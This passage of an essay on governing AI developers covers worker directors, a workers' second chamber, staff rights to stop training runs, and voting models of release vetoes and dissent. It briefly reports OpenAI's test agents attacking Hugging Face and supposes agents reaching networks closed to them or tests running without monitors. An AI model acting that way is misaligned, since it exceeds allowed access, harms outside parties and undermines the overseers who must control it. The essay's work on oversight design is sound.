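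These two studies have stronger designs than most of the evidence on minority powers, because the law decided which companies had worker directors. They are good evidence that a few such directors do not cripple a company. They offer much less evidence on safety, where the closest measure is the Finnish result on the workers' own health. Neither study tested whether worker directors stop a company from endangering its customers or the public.

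A director elected by OpenAI's staff would very likely have heard about the launch of ChatGPT beforehand and, even without the power to delay it, could have told outside directors such as Helen Toner. The Finnish evidence suggests that this sharing of information is the main benefit a developer could expect from one or two worker directors.

### Ferreras's second chamber

*Ethical and Safe AI Development*, by the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025), proposes giving workers much more than a minority of board seats. The staff, whom she calls "labour investors", would elect a second chamber alongside the board. The two chambers would choose the top executives together, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Ferreras compares a company run only by shareholders to a Britain ruled by the House of Lords with no House of Commons.

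Ferreras argues that AI changes quickly and that people inside the companies understand new dangers long before regulators do. Rules written from outside may therefore be too strict, too late or too easy for companies to shape. Protection for whistleblowers, such as the reporting rights in California's SB 53, helps only after someone has decided to challenge an employer. Ferreras wants workers' doubts to count each time the company makes an important decision.

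In Germany's largest companies, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but investors choose the chair, who casts the deciding vote in a tie. Ferreras's design would remove that advantage by giving workers and investors separate chambers and requiring a majority in each to pass a proposal. She acknowledges that no country gives workers such power in an ordinary company, so there is no record of how her design would perform. The German and Finnish studies don't show this either, because the worker directors they examined could be outvoted.

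Many employees at AI developers hold shares or options worth more than their salaries. A delay could reduce the value of those holdings, so employees may side with management, as OpenAI's staff did in the letter that helped restore Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, so its employees can see daily how investors react to the company's plans. Most staff at the frontier developers did not sign "Pacing the Frontier", so nobody knows how they would vote in a workers' chamber.

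A workers' chamber that favoured speed could not force a release, because investors would also have to agree. Adding its veto would make any single release harder to approve or make no difference. The greater risk is in the choice of executives. If removing a chief executive had required both chambers' approval, OpenAI's staff could have kept Altman in 2023 without threatening to leave.

Ferreras's essay also leaves no obvious place for bodies that represent neither investors nor workers, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If workers took half the power, the trust would have to give up some of its own, possibly to people with a larger financial stake in the company. A developer could reduce this problem by giving workers a veto only over decisions that weaken safety rules, without changing how executives are chosen.

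### A stop right for staff who run AI models

A worker with a legal right to stop dangerous work can use it without the support of most employees. At an AI developer, the staff who run training, tests and internal AI agents could elect a few safety representatives, whom managers would have no power to appoint or remove. Each representative would need access to the logs and monitoring alerts for the systems in their area, as Swedish representatives have to the documents they need.

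Swedish law lets a representative stop work that endangers employees, so a representative at a Swedish AI company could not use it to stop a training run that endangers only people outside the company. A rule for AI would need a different trigger, such as a list of events that justify a stop. These could include an agent reaching a network that should be closed to it, or a test running without its required monitors. The representative would first ask the person in charge to fix the problem, and could halt the activity if that failed.

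To pause a training run, engineers would save the model's current state and later continue from the same point. A two-day stop in a 90-day run would add about 2 percent to its length. For internal deployment, they could cut off the model's access to tools or switch colleagues to an earlier version. Either measure would cost money in idle computers and lost work, but much less than abandoning the project.

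Managers would then have to repair the fault or call in an outside reviewer. The METR employees embedded at Anthropic are the closest to resident inspectors, and could probably find out within a day whether a monitor was running. But they have no power to rule on a work stoppage and depend on Anthropic for access. A public authority with its own engineers would be more independent.

Until such an authority exists, the rule needs a default for when a stop ends. If the stop lasted until an outside ruling and nobody could give one, a single employee would have a veto. If managers could restart the work whenever they liked, the right would have little effect. One compromise is to have the stop last 72 hours, unless an outside reviewer clears the activity sooner. After that, only directors with no role in the project could approve a restart, and they would have to record their reasons.

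OpenAI's 30-minute rule already serves some of the same purpose, but a right in law or in an enforceable contract would remain if management changed its mind. It would also let a representative act on a danger that the monitoring system had missed.

The representatives would need stronger protection than OpenAI's staff have now. The contract could copy Sweden's ban on giving representatives worse conditions and state that the ban covers share grants, promotions and access to projects. It should also rule out claims against them for the cost of computers left idle by a stop. Representatives would also need written permission to discuss the stop with the outside reviewer, because SB 53 does not cover such conversations and few employees would rely on a verbal assurance after the dismissals at OpenAI.

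### Where the comparison fails

The installers on Lundblad's roof were the people who might fall, so they had a strong reason to welcome the stop, and a union had appointed Lundblad to represent workers like them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the main victim was another company, which had no vote in choosing anyone at OpenAI. AI staff would bear much of the burden of a delay but face little of the immediate danger, so even a conscientious representative would feel pressure from colleagues not to stop work. Embedded evaluators should therefore be able to trigger a stop as well.

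The danger is also harder to see than the installers' missing harnesses, which anyone driving past could notice. A closer parallel is a work stoppage at a Stockholm hotel in March 2026, described in Arbetet's *Larm om asbest på hotell Sheraton* (2026). Electricians had reportedly disturbed asbestos during a renovation. After the latest incident, the client replied that nobody had tested the material but that experts' statements had persuaded it to start a clean-up. The electricians' side rejected that answer and stopped the work.

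A laboratory can establish whether a material contains asbestos, but no test can establish with similar confidence whether an AI model will do serious harm if it escapes. The Swedish rule on heights suggests a way to avoid some of this uncertainty. Under that rule, missing protection above two metres is enough to justify stopping work, so nobody has to calculate the chance of a fall. A workers' representative at an AI developer could likewise cite a missing monitor or an open network connection without having to predict an attack. This approach would miss a model that is dangerous in some new way even though every listed safeguard is working. For such a model, a right to a written answer, backed by an outside body as in Sweden, would fit better than an immediate stop.

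Sweden's authority can respond within a day because it has enough inspectors. It carried out 28,531 inspections in 2025, about 110 per full-time inspector, which implies roughly 260 inspectors. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than Swedish workplaces, so an AI authority could be much smaller. But its engineers would need to know each company's systems before an emergency and examine the logs themselves, because relying on the developer's documents could repeat what happened at Ica's warehouse.

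Software can also act faster than any inspector or representative. The attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend, when an elected representative might not have been at work. In a case like that, automatic monitors would have to stop the work first, and the representative's power would matter more when managers wanted to restart it. If a representative could have refused the restart of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026, there would have been time to read the logs, and OpenAI would have had to convince someone outside the project that its test environment was secure.

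## Models and experiments on vetoes and dissent

Nobody knows how many of Sweden's work stoppages were false alarms, or whether the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested kept anything dangerous from the public. Economists have calculated how a veto should change the rates of false alarms and missed dangers if reviewers are wrong at a known rate. In laboratory experiments, researchers have given groups tasks with a right answer and counted their mistakes.

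### One reviewer or two

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared two ways for an organisation to choose projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two reviewers, so each has a veto. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it alone. In both, reviewers approve good projects more often than bad ones but make mistakes about each kind, and they tell each other only yes or no.

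Suppose an AI developer proposes 100 releases, of which 10 are unsafe. Each reviewer approves 30 percent of the unsafe releases and 90 percent of the safe ones. On average, a single reviewer lets through 3 unsafe releases and stops 9 safe ones. If two reviewers judge independently and both must approve, only 9 percent of unsafe releases get through (30 percent of 30 percent), or 0.9 on average. But only 81 percent of safe releases get through, so the reviewers stop an average of 17.1.

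| Rule | Unsafe releases let through | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Either of two can approve | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Both of two must approve | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| Two of three must approve | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| All three must approve | 0.3 | 24.4 |

The second veto prevents 2.1 missed hazards and causes 8.1 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than about 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm (8.1 divided by 2.1). A third veto prevents only 0.63 more missed hazards and adds 7.29 false alarms, which raises the threshold to about 11.6. The threshold triples again with each further veto.

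Sah and Stiglitz explain the result by looking at cases where reviewers disagree. In this example, two reviewers would disagree on 20.4 releases, of which 16.2 are safe and 4.2 unsafe. Giving both a veto stops all of them, which makes sense only if the unsafe releases would do more harm than the safe ones would do good. Even a third veto is easy to justify for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, while a single reviewer is probably enough for one that sometimes gives poor cooking advice.

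The threshold also depends on the share of proposals that are unsafe. If only 1 release in 100 were unsafe, the second veto would be worthwhile only if a missed hazard did more than about 42 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 30 in 100 were unsafe, it would be worthwhile whenever a missed hazard did more harm than a false alarm. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the model to any number of reviewers and found that an organisation facing worse proposals should require more approvals. Nobody knows what share of proposed AI releases is unsafe, but it is presumably higher among models that have crossed one of OpenAI's risk thresholds, which is a reason to reserve extra vetoes for those models.

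A third reviewer can help without having a veto. When two of three reviewers must approve, the developer lets through fewer unsafe releases than with one reviewer and stops fewer safe ones. Giving each reviewer a veto instead is worthwhile only when the ratio is above 11.6. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation with enough reviewers, suitably arranged, could make almost no mistakes, and that only the cost of reviewing prevents this.

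A second review can also delay a release. If the second reviewer examines only what the first has passed, the two carry out 184 reviews instead of 200, but every release that passes must wait for two reviews, one after the other. Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay can reduce a project's value because competitors may act first. An AI developer would save little work by reviewing in sequence, and should probably have both reviewers start on the same day.

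### When reviewers share their information

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but two directors who read the same report from management are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict half the time, the second veto prevents 1.05 missed hazards instead of 2.1 and adds 4.05 false alarms instead of 8.1. Both numbers halve, so their ratio doesn't change and the threshold stays at 3.9.

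The problem is worse when reviewers share only their blind spots. Both may miss a dangerous capability that the report leaves out, yet they can still worry about different things in a safe model. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict on half of the unsafe releases but judges all the safe ones independently. The second veto then prevents 1.05 missed hazards but still adds 8.1 false alarms, which raises the threshold to about 7.7. If the two reviewers always miss the same hazards, the second veto prevents no missed hazards and only adds false alarms.

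A developer may gain more by letting its second reviewer run separate tests than by adding a third who reads the same summary. This strengthens the case for giving METR and other embedded evaluators direct access to logs and staff.

Pressure from above can also make reviewers agree. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts that may have been captured, so that someone else controls the judges' votes. A unanimous vote looks much the same from a captured court as from an honest one, while a lone dissent suggests that at least one judge was free to disagree. The paper uses this to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. Unanimous approval from reviewers whom management appoints and can replace is likewise weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, though it would be absurd for a developer to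 block every model that all its reviewers liked.

### What an expiring delay changes

A right to delay a release does less harm than a permanent block when the alarm is false, but it may also prevent fewer hazards. Suppose that permanently blocking a safe model loses the equivalent of a year of its benefits, so a one-month delay loses a twelfth as much. Suppose also that a month is long enough to repair or abandon half of the unsafe releases that the second reviewer catches.

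If the second reviewer has a delay right instead of a veto, it prevents 1.05 missed hazards. The 8.1 additional false alarms are together as bad as 0.675 permanent blocks. The delay right is therefore worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than about 0.64 times as bad as a permanent block, whereas the threshold for the veto is 3.9 times.

The veto still prevents more hazards in total. On these numbers, it is better than the delay right only if a missed hazard is more than about 7.1 times as bad as a permanent block.

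How useful a delay right is depends heavily on what people do during the month. If they repaired or abandoned only one in twenty of the unsafe releases, the delay right would be worthwhile only above a ratio of 6.4, and the veto would be the better option. A delay right should therefore come with the staff and computing power to repeat the disputed test, because otherwise the developer may release the same unsafe model a month later.

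### Approving against the evidence

The arithmetic so far also assumes that reviewers vote according to what they find. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that sensible people may not do so when a decision must be unanimous. Their argument concerns juries that need every vote to convict, but it applies equally to a release that needs every reviewer's approval.

Suppose three reviewers must all approve a model before it is released. Before testing, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer privately runs a test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and all three consider releasing an unsafe model and blocking a safe one equally bad. One of them, Carla, gets a bad result. Her vote matters only if the other two approve, because otherwise the release is blocked anyway. If the other two vote according to their tests, their approval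 means they both got good results. Two good results and one bad one leave a 70 percent chance that the model is safe, so Carla should approve it.

The others can reason in the same way, which makes their approval less reassuring to Carla. In the model's equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour, a reviewer with a bad result approves about 31 percent of the time. With six reviewers, the figure rises to about 65 percent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's formula then gives these results:

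| Reviewers, all of whom must approve | How they vote | Chance an unsafe model gets through | Chance they stop a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | By their own test | 3% | 66% |
| Three | Strategically | 14% | 50% |
| Six | By their own test | Under 0.1% | 88% |
| Six | Strategically | 19% | 48% |

Doubling the number of people with a veto makes an unsafe release more likely if they vote strategically, even if they are all diligent and honest. Each gives too little weight to a worrying result because it seems unlikely that everyone else would approve a dangerous model.

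Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real jurors talk to each other, and that when a jury cannot agree, the result is a mistrial instead of an acquittal. He showed that either feature can give jurors good reason to vote by their own evidence, and that unanimity can then prevent errors better than other rules. If Carla and her colleagues compare their test results before voting, she no longer has to guess what they found. A right to delay is partly like a mistrial, because a disagreement leads to more testing and another vote.

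Discussion helps less when people want different things. If Carla believes her colleagues are far too eager to release models, she may exaggerate a bad result or keep a good one to herself. A safety team and a product team could easily have this problem. They could reduce it by running the tests automatically and sending the results to everyone at the same time, so nobody can choose what to share.

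### Testing the theory with jars and balls

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory with groups of three and six. The players had to work out which of two jars the experimenters were using. Each privately saw one ball, whose colour pointed to the right jar 70 percent of the time. Some groups decided by majority, and others had to be unanimous to choose the jar that stood for conviction. Some could also take a non-binding vote first.

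When conviction needed unanimity and there was no straw vote, players voted to convict against their own evidence roughly 36 percent of the time in groups of three and 48 percent in groups of six. The theory predicted 31 and 65 percent, so players did vote strategically, but less than predicted in the larger groups.

If six people vote against their evidence 48 percent of the time and otherwise follow it, the chance of a wrongful conviction is about 7 percent, not the 19 percent that the theory predicts. In the experiment, the players' strategic voting weakened the veto, but wrongful convictions were still rarer under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's warning.

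A later experiment, *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022), helps explain why. Some groups voted all at once and others one person at a time. Players who saw earlier votes learned from them, but those who voted simultaneously did not reliably work out what it would mean if their own vote were decisive. Carla's reasoning is therefore more tempting if she can see two signatures already on the form. A developer that wants independent judgments should collect all the reviewers' verdicts before revealing any.

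Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let larger groups, of nine players, exchange messages freely before voting. They tested simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity rules, both with players whose interests matched and with players whose interests conflicted. The three rules led to clearly different results without discussion, broadly as the theory predicts, but discussion reduced the differences and improved decisions under every rule. Players mostly messaged the whole group and told the truth about what they had seen.

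Sharing evidence can greatly reduce errors when each person has a different piece of it. If each ball indicates the right answer 70 percent of the time, one player relying on a single ball is wrong 30 percent of the time, while nine players who pool their balls and follow the majority colour are wrong about 10 percent of the time. For a developer, this suggests that a right to see and discuss the evidence may matter more than the number of votes needed for release.

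But the players could share what they knew for free. When experimenters charge for messages, the differences between voting rules return, and only groups that need unanimity keep talking as much. An engineer at OpenAI may have to consider confidentiality rules, an irritated manager and the recent dismissal of three colleagues before sending a message. A veto could be useful in those conditions partly because the majority has to listen to whoever holds it.

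Players in these experiments also knew exactly how reliable their evidence was, whereas a reviewer who tests an AI model for dangerous behaviour does not know whether the test is right 70 or 95 percent of the time. If all the reviewers trust a test too much, combining their results through discussion cannot correct for that.

### Optimistic developers and pessimistic reviewers

When either of two reviewers can approve a project alone, more bad projects get through. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described a broader version of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each goes ahead if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. Only one person needs to act, so the most optimistic of them effectively decides. The more people who can act, the more likely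 it is that one has badly overestimated the benefits.

Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of unsafe model, and each relies on one reviewer who passes 30 percent of unsafe models. The chance that at least one developer releases one is about 83 percent. If all five add a second, independent reviewer with a veto and the same error rate, the chance falls to about 38 percent. If only one developer does so, the chance is still about 78 percent.

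These figures support Anthropic's argument that caution at one company may achieve little, and Dario Amodei's later call for the whole industry to slow down. But they are based on the assumption that the first release does all the damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a veto at OpenAI could have prevented that attack whatever other developers did. One developer's restraint matters more when its own systems cause the harm than when the harm comes from a capability that every rival will soon offer.

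Giving several people a veto can block many safe models. Suppose five people can each veto a release, and each wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe models, independently of the others. Since one objection is enough, the most pessimistic person decides, and about 41 percent of safe models would be blocked. An unsafe model would almost never get through, because all five people would have to miss the danger.

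Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg think that people who could act alone should give some weight to others in the same position having chosen not to. Such people might talk to each other first, follow the majority or let an institution decide. A lone veto holder could apply the same advice by asking whether the others saw the same evidence. If they did and were not worried, the objection is more likely to be a false alarm, but if only the objector has seen the evidence, the others' silence is weak evidence against the objection.

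Veto holders who take this modesty too far would repeat Carla's mistake of deferring to colleagues whose evidence she had not seen. They should therefore compare evidence before deciding how much to defer. Requiring any two of the five to agree before blocking a release would also help. If the five judge independently, at least two would object to about 97 percent of unsafe models but only about 8 percent of safe ones.

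### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A dissenter who loses the vote can still help a group by making its members think differently. In *Minority Influence, Divergent Thinking and Detection of Correct Solutions*, Nemeth and Kwan (1987) showed people strings of letters and asked which three-letter word they noticed first. Some then learned that most of their group had read the word backwards, and others that only one person had. When asked later to find as many words as possible, people who had heard about a majority mostly copied its backward reading. Those who had heard about one dissenter read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

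Many organisations try to get this benefit by asking someone to argue against the favoured plan as a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared this technique with a person who really disagreed. In the three versions they tried, the group either did not know the devil's advocate's real view, knew that it matched the role, or knew that it did not. The real dissenter prompted more original thinking than the devil's advocate did in any version.

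The number of original ideas a group produces does not measure how good its decisions are, and a safety review needs correct objections more than clever ones. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) measured something closer to what a review does by recording which further information groups chose to read. The participants were 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same option tended to pick material that supported it. Having a member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

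Devil's advocates still have some value. Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. If everyone at a developer's release meeting favours the release, asking one of them to argue against it is worthwhile. But if an evaluator outside the meeting thinks the model is dangerous, the developer should invite that evaluator instead of assigning a devil's advocate.

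The volunteers in these experiments had little to lose by disagreeing, but many people who filed objections at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said their careers suffered. If a developer punishes real dissenters, eventually only assigned devil's advocates will object.

### Information that nobody has put together

Dissent seems especially useful when each member of a group knows something the others do not. Psychologists test this with a "hidden profile", a task in which each person's information points to the wrong answer and only the combined information reveals the right one. OpenAI had a similar problem before the attack on Hugging Face, because the warning signs its staff noticed were less alarming separately than together.

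In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three people to choose the best of four job candidates in a hidden-profile task. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when nobody favoured the right candidate at first, and better still when one member did. Disagreement made the discussion more thorough and, to some extent, less biased.

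For a right to object, the most interesting groups are those whose members disagreed but were all wrong. An objector can be useful without having found the real danger. An engineer who wrongly blames a strange network message on a hacker may still prompt someone else to mention last week's server crash. Judging objectors only by whether they were right would miss this benefit and discourage people from speaking before they are certain.

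It is well established that groups have difficulty pooling information. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups spent much more time on information everyone already had than on information only one member had. When the necessary information was split among members (a "hidden profile"), groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than when every member had all the information from the start.

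This result supports giving reviewers the raw evidence rather than relying on a good discussion to bring it out. But experimenters design a hidden profile so that the pieces of information together point to one answer. Real test results for an AI model may contradict each other, and the missing information may be from a test that nobody has run.

### What unanimity does to a discussion

Few researchers have been able to listen to real juries. According to *Jury Decision Making*, a review of the field, researchers recorded several deliberations in a US federal court in 1955, and the public outcry led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room. Since then, much of what researchers know about jury discussions has come from mock juries.

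In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed a filmed reconstruction of a murder trial to 828 people from Massachusetts jury pools. They divided them into 69 juries of 12, which needed either 12, 10 or 8 votes for a verdict:

| Votes needed | Average deliberation |
|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 138 minutes |
| 10 of 12 | 103 minutes |
| 8 of 12 | 75 minutes |

The juries that had to be unanimous took almost twice as long as those that needed eight votes. They more often began by discussing the evidence, while majority-rule juries tended to vote early and then argue for a side. Under majority rule, people in small factions spoke less, since the others could reach a verdict without them. The voting rule affected the length and style of the discussion more clearly than it affected the verdicts.

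*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to expect longer discussions to produce better decisions. In their model, committee members keep gathering information until enough of them agree to stop. Rules closer to unanimity make them deliberate for longer and decide more accurately, while a simple majority rule makes it easier for a few impatient members to end the discussion too soon. Managers eager to launch before a rival are impatient in this way, so this is a good argument for requiring more than a bare majority to release a high-risk AI model.

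An additional 63 minutes of discussion is a trivial delay for an AI developer, but the same rule could delay a release by much longer if reviewers need a new test that takes days. The mock jurors also had a complete trial to discuss, with lawyers presenting both sides, whereas reviewers at an AI developer often begin with management's side. Reviewers also have to work with the same managers on the next release, while real jurors are dismissed after the verdict. A long discussion of one-sided evidence may only make reviewers confident in a bad decision.
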